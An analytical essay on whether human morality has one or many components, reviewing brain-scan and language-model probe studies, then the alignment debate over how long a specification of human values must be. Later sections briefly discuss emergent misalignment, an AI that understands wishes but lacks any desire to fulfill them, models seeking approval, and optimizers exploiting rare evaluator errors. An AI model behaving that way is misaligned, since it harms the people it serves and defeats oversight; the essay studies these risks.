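Readers condemned cheating and lying more often than intentional harm. A pluralist who considers honesty a separate concern could have predicted this, and it seems to count against a theory that equates wrongness with perceived harm. But nobody rated how much harm each post involved, and a lie can do more damage than an insult. The percentages also show how often readers condemned an act, not how strongly, so a small lie that everyone thinks is slightly wrong would score 100 percent.

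What people choose to post also affects the comparison. Someone who knocks a stranger down for fun has little reason to ask the forum whether that was wrong, but someone who insults a rude uncle at a wedding might. So the intentional harms on the forum are probably milder, or more often provoked, than intentional harms in general. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that the worst cases are probably missing, and that they cannot say whether people would judge dishonesty more harshly than equally severe harm. A better test would compare verdicts on lies and insults that a separate group of readers had found equally hurtful.

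The researchers also compared their types with Haidt's foundations, using a dictionary of words associated with each foundation. The three kinds of fairness problem correlated with the fairness foundation at 0.20 to 0.29. Lying, revealing a secret and failing a relational expectation correlated below 0.1 with every foundation. Haidt's list may well miss these concerns, but a dictionary is also a crude measure, because a post can describe a betrayal in detail without using any word for disloyalty.

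The forum leaves out many people and moral concerns. Its posts are in English, and 44 percent of Reddit's users are under 30. None of the 29 types is about purity, and the only ones that mention authority are about whether to report someone to an authority. A devout person worried about a forbidden food would be more likely to ask a priest or a rabbi than to post on Reddit.

To check whether their results applied more widely, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. The types that were common on Reddit also tended to be common here (a correlation of 0.73), although unintended harm was now the most common. The types that Reddit users condemned most also tended to seem most wrong to a separate group of raters (0.68). These results largely address the concern that Reddit users are young,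 but wrongs that people have no doubts about are still missing, because the question again asked for cases they were unsure of.

### What an act says about a person

If morality has several domains, an act in one of them might reveal more about a person than an act in another. Adams, Ybarra and Schwabe (2026), in *Separate and unequal*, tested this with domains drawn from Curry's theory and from Rai and Fiske's. They first asked people to suggest real behaviors for each domain, then asked others to sort the behaviors into the domains. The sorting went badly enough that they merged some domains and dropped others. They dropped group loyalty, for instance, because people assigned too many behaviors to it. Seven domains remained: family, reciprocity, bravery, hierarchy, equality, property and communal sharing.

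In the first study, 60 Americans read one sentence about each of 14 men, such as "Mark helped a member of his family" or "Alan failed to respect someone else's property." They rated how principled, ethical and morally upstanding each man was. The difference in ratings between the man who acted well and the man who acted badly was larger for equality and property than for the other five domains. Participants were also more likely to attribute behavior in these two domains to the man's character than to his situation. Across all three studies, people's inferences about a person's character and their willingness to cooperate with that person differed by domain.

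This result fits pluralism, but a monist could also have predicted it, because the acts probably differ in how harmful they seem. Failing to respect someone's property suggests theft or vandalism, while failing to honor a superior's rules might mean arriving late. The sentences also differ in scope. The good man in the equality domain "showed equal kindness and compassion to all others", which describes a way of life and includes care as well as equality, whereas Mark helped one relative, perhaps once. Since the first study used only one good and one bad sentence per domain, its results could be due to their wording. To show that the domains themselves matter, researchers would need to test many acts from each, matched for severity and for how often the person does them.

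### Shared regions, different patterns

Brain scans might seem to offer a more direct way to count moral processes. For *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Hopp, Amir and colleagues scanned 64 people, mostly young adults connected with a university, as they read short descriptions of behavior and rated how wrong each behavior was. Some behaviors violated a moral foundation, while others, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, violated only a social norm. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, a monist would expect the same brain activity for every kind of moral wrong, whereas a pluralist would expect differences.

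Hopp's team found that moral wrongs of all kinds produced more activity than breaches of social norms in a network that people also use to work out what others think and intend. Across the whole brain, however, each foundation had its own pattern of activity. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and two tasks can produce the same average activity across a region while differing from cube to cube. If three cubes have activity levels of 1, 2 and 3 during one task and 3, 2 and 1 during another, the average is 2 both times, but the patterns differ. Tasoff (2023), in *Moral reasoning found to display characteristic patterns in the brain*, explains that the researchers trained a program on the patterns of all participants but one, and then used it to classify the remaining person's. The program reliably identified which foundation the person was judging.

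Hopp compares this to vision. Faces and houses both activate the ventral temporal cortex, but researchers can tell from the pattern of activity there which one a person is looking at. The comparison also shows why separable patterns need not mean separate systems. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues found that they could use patterns in the same region to tell whether people were looking at shoes, chairs, bottles or scissors. This does not imply that the brain has a separate system for each kind of object. The brain has to represent things differently to tell them apart, even when it processes them in the same way.

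The patterns may reflect differences that are not moral. *MoralNet* (2025) reports that a program could distinguish ten moral categories of photograph using only activity in the occipital lobe, which handles vision. Photographs in different categories presumably look different, as a fistfight looks different from a filthy kitchen. Written descriptions have a similar problem, because stories about authority tend to mention bosses and parents, and stories about purity tend to mention bodies.

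Hopp's team also used stories that had been selected to be distinguishable. Scott Clifford and colleagues published this standard set in 2015, after checking that people assigned each story to the intended foundation. The stories also differ in severity. *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory* (Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) used the same set and reported an average wrongness rating, on a four-point scale, of about 3.1 for purity but only 2.2 for loyalty. A program could therefore partly distinguish the two by how bad the stories seemed.

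Khoudary and colleagues stated in advance what would count as support for separate foundations. They scanned 27 people and looked for uncorrelated dimensions that linked brain activity to the type of story. One dimension for each foundation would have been strong evidence for Haidt's theory, and one each for the individualizing and binding groups would have been weaker evidence. They found two dimensions, but these didn't match the two groups. One mainly separated breaches of social norms from several kinds of moral wrong, especially disloyalty and impurity. When they compared the individualizing and binding foundations directly, they found no reliable difference until they left out authority, an idea they got from their first analysis. Hopp's team, by contrast, thought the division between the two groups showed up surprisingly well.

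Khoudary and colleagues point out that a complete failure to find the foundations in brain scans would not have counted against Haidt either, since he doesn't claim that each one has its own place in the brain. Scans can therefore support his theory but can't weaken it.

The best neural evidence for something unified in moral judgment comes from a later preprint, *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations of Moral Wrongness*. Hopp, Youk and colleagues looked for a single pattern of brain activity that would predict how wrong a person found an act, whichever moral foundation it violated. They developed the pattern with 64 people and tested it on three new groups totalling 87 people. Even when they excluded the occipital lobe, the pattern's predictions correlated with the new groups' ratings at 0.54, 0.51 and 0.39.

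A shared pattern for wrongness is compatible with both monism and pluralism. Pluralists accept that people can judge whether a betrayal is worse than a theft, which requires putting both on a common scale at some point, even if different processes detected them. The result would support Gray in particular only if the shared pattern tracked harm. Researchers could test this by training a program to predict how harmful people find assaults and injuries, then checking whether it also predicts how wrong they find disloyal and impure acts. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026) now provides data for such tests from four studies of 152 people. All four used the same standard stories, however, so they share any peculiarities of those stories.

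### Moral directions in language models

Language models learn to predict text, and in doing so form internal representations of what it is about. A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some property of the sentence by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers adjust the weights until, for example, sentences about betrayal get high totals and neutral sentences get low ones. The weights then define a direction in the space, pointing from "neutral" towards "betrayal".

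Researchers compare two directions using their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The cosines between the directions for loyalty, purity and other moral concerns should be close to 1 if a model represents every concern as harm, and close to 0 if the concerns have nothing in common.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models. For each of Haidt's five foundations, they averaged a model's internal activations for stories about that foundation, including Clifford's, and subtracted the average for contrasting stories. The difference gave a direction for that foundation. These directions also helped to identify the foundations in Reddit posts that people had labeled. Shifting a model's activations along a direction changed its moral answers in predictable ways,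 so its answers depended on this information. The researchers conclude that the separation between the foundations supports pluralism over accounts based on harm alone.

That conclusion doesn't follow when each foundation's stories are contrasted with stories about the other foundations. Suppose a model represents every moral story with a large shared component *s*, perhaps for harm, and a small component specific to its foundation, such as *c* for care. The average for care stories is *s* + *c*, and the average for the others is *s* + *o*, where *o* is the average of their specific components. The difference is *c* − *o*, with the shared component cancelled however large it was, so this method would find separate directions even in a model that mostly represented harm. Yu and colleagues also made directions by contrasting each foundation with breaches of social norms, which keeps whatever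 the moral stories share and the social ones lack. They used these directions to look for finer-grained features inside the models.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a fairer comparison in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. Six probes, one for each foundation including liberty, were trained to distinguish sentences about that foundation from matched neutral ones. In three small open models, the probes' directions partly overlapped, with an average cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Probes for unrelated non-moral concepts, made in the same way, had an average cosine of 0.013. A cosine of 0.26 would result if a shared component made up 26 percent of each direction's squared length and the rest were unrelated.

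These results give some support to both monism and pluralism. The directions for the moral concepts share a component that the non-moral ones lack, but most of each direction is distinct. The shared component could represent harm, moral disapproval in general, or emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson says the experiment did not rule out. The overlap may also be larger than it looks. Each probe has 2,049 parameters fitted to 64 sentences, and random errors in the directions pull their cosines towards zero, just as noise in a questionnaire weakens correlations.

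Reblitz-Richardson also found no sign that the individualizing and binding foundations form separate groups, but the test could hardly have detected it. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so Haidt's division would fit best by chance one time in ten, and researchers usually require a probability below one in twenty. The most consistent pair was care and purity, which Haidt's theory puts in different groups.

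Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, also found a link between care and purity, in the ratings 21 models gave to 116 of Clifford's stories. Models that judged impurity more harshly tended to judge harm more harshly too, while care and fairness were not strongly related. Gray might take this as a hint that impurity is a kind of harm. Kirgis suggests a more mundane explanation, that developers train their models to avoid anything toxic. Ratings for loyalty, authority and purity were also correlated, as Haidt would expect. But just as differences between people reveal little about the processes inside one mind, these differences between models reveal little about the processes inside any one model.

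Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 kinds of moral dilemma. In one example, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. The directions for care and authority together accounted for some of the direction for such dilemmas, but less than half. The model may therefore represent something about the conflict that a list of foundations would miss, though some of the remainder is probably noise because there were only 20 examples of each kind of dilemma.

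Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generated the sentences for these probes from a few human examples, so the directions may partly reflect how that model writes about loyalty or purity.

Even with perfect probes, the evidence would be about text. Language models learn from what people write about morality, including sermons, newspaper columns and psychology papers on moral foundations, and not from the quick reactions that Haidt and Gray are trying to explain. People write about betrayal and contamination in different words, so a model has to distinguish the two to predict those words, whether or not people judge both by the same process. Finding that distinction in a model is therefore not evidence that people judge them by separate processes.

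## How short a specification of human values could be (2007–2026)

A language model learns to tell betrayal from contamination from an enormous amount of text. Anyone specifying human values for a machine without that background would have to supply the distinction and all the other necessary knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that no short text could contain all of this.

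Yudkowsky argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes a chosen outcome happen. Its user wants to save their mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user picks her out with a photograph and sets the pump to maximize her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. The user also cares about her health, her state of mind and the family dog, and can't predict which of these the next outcome will sacrifice.

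Yudkowsky accepts that a finite message could describe every judgment a person would make. The description length (or Kolmogorov complexity) of that person's judgments is the length, in bits, of the shortest such message written for a reader with no prior knowledge of the subject. Yudkowsky argues that this length is large for human values.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* (2016), a wiki page by Yudkowsky and others, illustrates the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The list includes life, pleasure, friendship, justice, freedom, peace, knowledge, beauty, adventure and a good reputation. Happiness can't replace the others, because although a little more freedom may make people happier, a powerful machine designed only to maximize happiness would produce vast numbers of blissful brains with no freedom.

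Theories of moral judgment cover only part of this list. Hardly anyone thinks it is morally wrong to find a sunset dull or to know nothing about astronomy, yet most people would be sorry to lose beauty and knowledge. A machine that never did anything people condemn could still build a world without music. So even if Gray's or Haidt's theory of moral judgment were complete, it would leave out some of what people value.

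The thesis combines three claims: that value consists of many independent facts, that no simple principle generates them, and that small mistakes in specifying them have serious consequences. Arbital offers a counting argument for the second claim. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and fewer than 1 in 10²⁴ can be compressed to 990 bytes, because there are far fewer strings of that length. But this is weak evidence about values, which are not random strings because evolution and culture produced them. Photographs, for example, compress well, although random arrays of pixels do not. The history of failed attempts to reduce all value to pleasure or some other principle is better evidence.

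The example for the third claim is an AI whose definition of a good life includes everything except that someone has to be conscious to enjoy it. That definition might be 95 percent complete and still produce nothing of value. This shows that one omission would be disastrous, but others might do much less harm, since a future that lacked only adventure could still be good.

Arbital also contrasts value with truth-finding. A few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, help with every factual question, so minds that evolved to find fruit could later discover general relativity. If value has no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may fail at a fourth. Even if the core were perceived harm, as a monist might propose, the AI would have to know who can suffer and what counts as damage to apply it to a new case, and those facts could be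 what makes the specification long.

In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky guessed that a specification of human values might be a few tens of thousands of bits long, and added that any length between a hundred and a billion bits would pose about the same problem. His example figure, 13,333 bits, would store about 1,700 characters of plain text, which is less than a page, but a page of English works only for a reader who already understands the words.

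### What a specification would contain

A written specification would need detectors that recognize each moral concern, a rule for combining them, settings for different cultures and people, and exceptions. Psychologists who count moral concerns mostly help with the combining rule, which may well be the shortest part.

Suppose the rule scores an act on each of the six foundations in the revised version of Haidt's theory, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. If each weight takes 8 bits, which allows 256 values, all six take 48 bits. A weighted sum can't forbid a taboo trade-off however large the gain, but a much more flexible rule could do so by using a table that gives a verdict for each combination of effects on the foundations. If an act can uphold, violate or not involve each foundation, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. An 8-bit verdict for each takes 5,832 bits,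 about as much as a short paragraph of text.

A detector for a concept such as betrayal needs a much longer specification. A machine has to distinguish a spy from a refugee, and a friend who gossips from one who breaks a confidence to prevent a suicide, which requires some grasp of groups, promises, secrets and motives. Arbital compares defining worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a formal rule that recognizes pictures of cats, a task that programmers found hopeless until machines could learn from examples.

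Reblitz-Richardson's probes give a rough sense of scale. One probe has 2,049 parameters and, at 16 bits each, takes 32,784 bits, almost 700 times as much as the six weights together. It works only inside a model that already represents people, groups and promises, so a reader without the model would also need those representations.

The length of the settings depends on whose values the specification describes. Six 8-bit weights for each of 8 billion people would take 384 billion bits, or 48 gigabytes. Correlations between the weights would allow some compression. An AI could also learn people's weights by asking them, and the specification would then need only a method for doing so.

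An exception is short if it uses concepts that the specification already defines. For example, lying is usually wrong, but not when planning a surprise party. A list of 1,000 exceptions, each linking one of 4,096 rules to one of 4,096 situations, would take 24,000 bits (12 bits for the rule and 12 for the situation, per exception). But an exception for bluffing in poker also needs a detector for bluffing if the specification doesn't already include one.

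### One case under four theories

Suppose Nina's brother keeps collecting a disability benefit after he has recovered. Nina reports him to the welfare office, and he loses money he was spending on his children. Some people would admire her and others would never speak to her again. The table shows what each theory contributes to a verdict on Nina's decision and what someone would still have to write down.

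| Theory | What it supplies | What the specification must add |
|---|---|---|
| Dyadic morality | A template of agent, damage and patient | How vulnerable the brother, his children and the taxpayers are; whether a norm requires siblings to keep each other's secrets |
| Moral foundations | Six concerns | Whether the false claim triggers proportionality and the report triggers loyalty; how much weight each gets |
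| Relational models | Four patterns of relationship | Implementation rules for siblings and for citizens, and which relationship comes first here |
| Morality as cooperation | Seven problems of cooperation | What each person gains and loses; whether the relevant group is the family or the country; which custom people follow |

Dyadic morality has the shortest list of concerns, but this does little to shorten the specification. If the specification counts only the brother and his children as victims, Nina did wrong. If it also counts the taxpayers, each of whom lost less than a cent, her brother did wrong first. A machine can't learn from the theory which view a given society takes, so the specification has to include it. Moral foundations theory describes the same information as a fact about triggers and weights.

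On the cooperative theory, a specification of human values includes a choice between equilibria. In a society where everyone covers for relatives, a woman who reports her brother loses her family's help and gains nothing. If everyone reports fraud instead, she risks punishment by covering for him, and her relatives won't thank her for it. Both customs can sustain themselves, so game theory alone doesn't settle what Nina should have done.

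Every theory also needs the same background facts, such as that the man is Nina's brother, that he lied, and that the benefit comes from a common fund. A detector for lying is no shorter in a theory with one concern than in a theory with seven. The shortest description of people's verdicts depends only on the verdicts, so its length is the same whichever psychological theory is true.

A theory can still help people find a shorter description by revealing regularities. For example, an 8-bit verdict on each of Schein and Gray's 1,500 kinds of harm would take 12,000 bits. If every verdict followed from one 8-bit score for each of the 5 kinds of agent, 20 kinds of act and 15 kinds of patient, the 40 scores would take 320 bits. But nobody has shown that verdicts are this regular, and a pluralist could use the same regularity within each concern.

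### Are values learnable only if they have few dimensions?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that machines can learn human values only if those values vary along few dimensions. It suggests that evolution passed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behavior. The inconsistency of people's values is encouraging in this view, because compression that loses detail produces inconsistency.

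The post takes its numbers from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied programs that learn by watching an expert, such as a skilled driver. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of *k* features, such as whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The program doesn't know the weights. To do nearly as well as the expert, it is enough for the program to see *m* demonstrations, where

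m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The discount factor γ determines how much later steps count. At γ = 0.99, the program looks about 100 steps ahead.

The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, ε(1−γ) is 0.001, and its square is one millionth. For 10 features, the formula gives 20 million × ln 400, or about 120 million demonstrations. For 1,000 features, it gives 2 billion × ln 40,000, or about 21 billion. The post concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless because it would take so many demonstrations, but that values with few dimensions might be learnable.

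That doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of demonstrations. A better program might need far fewer, or a tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough. The post also wrongly describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 percent. Abbeel and Ng allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the discounted total can reach 1/(1−γ) = 100, and a shortfall of 0.1 is 0.1 percent of that. A 10 percent tolerance would be ε = 10, and about 2.1 million demonstrations would then be enough for 1,000 features, which is 10,000 times fewer than at ε = 0.1.

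In 2007, Syed and Schapire proved a tighter bound in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, with *k* appearing only inside the logarithm. With the post's settings, and ignoring other sources of error, their formula gives about 108 million demonstrations for 10 features and 191 million for 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in features less than doubles the number of demonstrations. They assumed that the program knows which features are good and which are bad, but dropping this assumption only about doubles the number of features, which has little effect on the number of demonstrations. Syed and Schapire also believed that their analysis of sample size applied to the earlier algorithm.

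The most important limitation for moral psychology is that both theorems take the features as given. A program that learns from a driver can already detect whether the car has crashed. Applied to values, the formula assumes that the machine can already recognize betrayal, degradation or harm wherever they occur, and only has to learn how much the expert cares about each. The formula does not count the information needed to recognize them.

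If perceived harm were the only feature that mattered, the machine would have to learn only whether harm is good or bad, which is one bit. Yet with the post's settings, Abbeel and Ng's formula still gives about 7.4 million demonstrations, because it depends on how precisely the machine must estimate the expert's average behavior, not on how much information values contain.

The post also proposes a test. If values have about 10 dimensions, a program that predicts people's choices between pairs of options should improve quickly and then level off after about 150 comparisons. Like factor analysis, the test could show how many dimensions people's choices vary along. But it would not show how long a definition of those dimensions must be, because the program would have to be able to interpret the options before it received any data on choices.

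### Goodness and elephants

Language models provide another argument for low dimensionality. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites *Alignment is Localized*, in which four components that accounted for about 15 percent of the variance reproduced nearly the full effect of training a model on human preferences. It also cites *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning*, which split preferences into 2,048 directions and tested the first 100. Most of the directions that worked best were among the first 40.

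A commenter cited emergent misalignment as further evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Later researchers could often control such behavior using one or a few directions in a model's internal activations. The commenter inferred that a model's understanding of morality depends on a very small part of its activation space.

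Another commenter objected that a model probably also has just one direction, or very few, for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The number could set how active the concept is in a model, but only because the rest of the model already represents trunks, tusks and savannas. In the same way, a direction for goodness can encode the model's estimate of how good something is without containing a definition of goodness.

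The first commenter accepted much of this and offered an upper limit on the specification's length. A model's conception of goodness must be somewhere in its weights. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupy 8 gigabytes, and they also encode knowledge of chemistry, French and football. So a decent approximation of goodness fits into less than 8 gigabytes.

This limit is useful but loose. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, 64 times the top of Yudkowsky's range. If only 1 percent of the model's weights represented goodness, they would still take up 640 million bits, far more than anyone could write by hand. The commenter also expected fewer than 10 components to explain most of the variation in how people rate actions. That could well be true, since a few factors also explain most of the variation in answers to moral questionnaires, but each component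 could still take millions of bits to define.

### The case for a compact specification

Better arguments for compactness start from how people acquire values. People aren't born with opinions about matters such as welfare fraud, so the genome has to supply only whatever generates those opinions from experience. Some alignment researchers guess that evolution hardcoded fewer than 1,000 components for this purpose, and probably fewer than 100, each about as complex as a crude face detector. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces motivation, imagines thousands of lines of pseudocode in the brainstem.

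These estimates don't conflict with Yudkowsky's. If each of 100 components took 10,000 bits, the total would be a million bits, well within the range of a hundred to a billion bits. The genome also sets a limit of roughly 0.8 gigabytes (about 3.1 billion bases at 2 bits each), and most of that has nothing to do with values.

But the limit applies only to what evolution supplies. As a commenter on the bottleneck post pointed out, a simple reward system can train a brain to have complicated values, because the brain also learns from a lifetime of complicated experience. Stone Age people had much the same genes as people today but held very different values. To get human values from the short generator, a reader would also need the experiences of a suitable childhood. Haidt's "first draft" has the same limitation.

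*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* suggests telling AI systems that human values are the preferences that evolution gave people, and letting AIs work out the details. These preferences would not rank all outcomes. They would clearly rule out killing everyone, for example, but often would not decide between individual freedom and social cohesion. A specification that leaves such questions open can omit many settings for particular cultures.

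The proposal is short because it leaves the details of people's evolved preferences to an enormous research project that evolutionary psychologists haven't finished. A more serious problem, raised by a critic in the comments, is that evolution also gave people ambition, a desire to dominate others, and favoritism towards their own tribe. The post replies that people also evolved a sense of fairness that extends to every member of their society, which now includes the whole world. That may be the best way to apply fairness today, but it doesn't follow from evolution alone. The specification therefore has to include someone's decision about which evolved preferences the AI should adopt.

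Cooperation might offer a way to avoid listing values at all. In *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, Hutchins (2024) imagines AI agents with different goals, such as making paperclips, earning profits and preserving biodiversity. They negotiate a moral code that restricts how each may pursue its goals. A good code gives every agent as much freedom as possible to pursue its goals without obstructing the others. Researchers could compare codes in simulations and gradually improve them with the same optimization methods they use to train AI.

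An advantage of this approach is that the code doesn't need to define beauty, knowledge or adventure, because people who want those things can pursue them themselves. Hutchins also expects the best code to be simple, since every extra rule restricts the agents and takes resources to enforce. If so, the programmers would have to write down only the agents, the payoffs and the search procedure.

However, the payoffs may contain much of the missing information. As in the mango tree example, a game can have several stable outcomes, some of them unappealing. Hutchins hopes the search will lead to a code that people would consider good, but does not claim to have shown this. Agents agree to a code because they benefit from other agents' cooperation. A very powerful AI might gain little from cooperating with people, just as people gain little from cooperating with most wild animals. Babies and people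 with severe disabilities also have little to bargain with. Programmers could require the code to protect them anyway, but would then be adding human values to the specification by hand.

### Is a pointer enough?

Hutchins and the evolutionary proposal both describe how a machine can find values, rather than listing the values. The complexity thesis explicitly allows for this, since in Arbital's wording it denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution. *The Pointers Problem* calls the remaining task the "compressed pointer problem": how to give a system a small amount of information that directs it to human values, so that it learns them appropriately.

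If a model has already learned moral concepts, the pointer could be very short. Singling out one of a million concepts takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made a similar case using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. MIRI's researchers had often described two difficulties: writing down a function that measures how good any outcome is, and getting an AI to care about that function. Barnett thought GPT-4 had made the first much easier. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer, so he thought a later model that also understood images and video could serve as the function.

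Barnett's point was that people could use GPT-4's judgments. A model that understood values but lied or stayed silent would be no help. He stressed that these judgments did not show that GPT-4 cared about people, and he did not accuse MIRI of thinking that AI would never understand human values. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value rules out programming values by hand, but implies little about how hard alignment is when machines learn.

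In a note added to the 2007 essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay was about how much information an AI's preferences must contain, not what the AI could predict. A superintelligence would know that people want their mothers to leave burning buildings alive, but, like a con artist who understands a victim's wishes perfectly, it might not want to fulfill them. Yudkowsky argued that predicting what people want takes only knowledge, and that the same information must also be in whatever steers the AI's actions.

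Other commenters replied that models trained to follow instructions both understand what people want and usually do it, such as when someone asks for a summary of a letter. Barnett made the same point a year after the original post, observing that these models rarely follow instructions as literally and disastrously as the machines in the older thought experiments. This is evidence that training can connect a model's behavior to its understanding of people's intentions. It doesn't show why the model behaves that way, because a model with the goal of helping and one with the goal of winning approval would both write the summary.

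A second problem arises if a powerful AI uses the model's verdicts as a goal. Suppose the model rates ordinary plans as well as a sensible person does, but gives a very high score to one terrible plan in a million. Someone who asks about ten plans will probably never notice. An AI that searches a billion plans for the highest score will come across about 1,000 of these mistakes and may choose one over every good plan, just as Yudkowsky's pump selects the gas main explosion.

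Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgment, and notes that the 2007 essay asked only for the judgments "you would make". But even a person's judgments would be a risky goal for an AI that searched for whatever that person would rate most highly, since people can be fooled too. The pointer might work much better if the AI used the verdicts to veto bad plans instead of trying to get the highest rating. Mistakenly approving a terrible plan would then matter only if the AI had proposed it for some other reason.

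A pointer can also single out the wrong concept. *The Pointers Problem* notes that standard machine learning can't identify people's values from their behavior alone. Someone who loses to a child at chess may be a poor player or may want the child to win, and the moves can be the same either way. A language model presumably has separate concepts for what is good, what most people call good, and what its trainers reward. A small error in the 20 bits meant to select one of these concepts could result in selecting another.

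Research from 2025 and 2026 gives the pointer argument some support. Betley and colleagues' training examples contained insecure code and nothing about Nazis, so the model must have drawn on a broader idea of bad behavior it already had. The commenter who raised this result suggested that training on good behavior might generalize just as widely. Preference training also seems mainly to select among things a model already represents, because teaching it human values from nothing would presumably take more than the four components in *Alignment is Localized*. Yu and colleagues shifted models' moral answers along a single direction, which suggests the same.

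The same results show that a pointer can easily move. Betley and colleagues trained a model that praised Nazis, although they had not set out to do so and someone who looked only at the training data might not have expected it. A small amount of information could therefore turn a model away from good behavior in general, just as it might turn one towards it.

If pointers work, the number of basic moral concerns will make little difference to how much people have to write, since the model will already have learned them all. The number will still affect how people check the result. An evaluator who believes that morality is entirely about harm might test only whether a model protects people from injury. An evaluator who accepts Curry's seven domains would also test loyalty, property and the rest, as well as conflicts between the 21 possible pairs of domains. Frankena's list would add beauty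 and knowledge, which neither evaluator would think to test.
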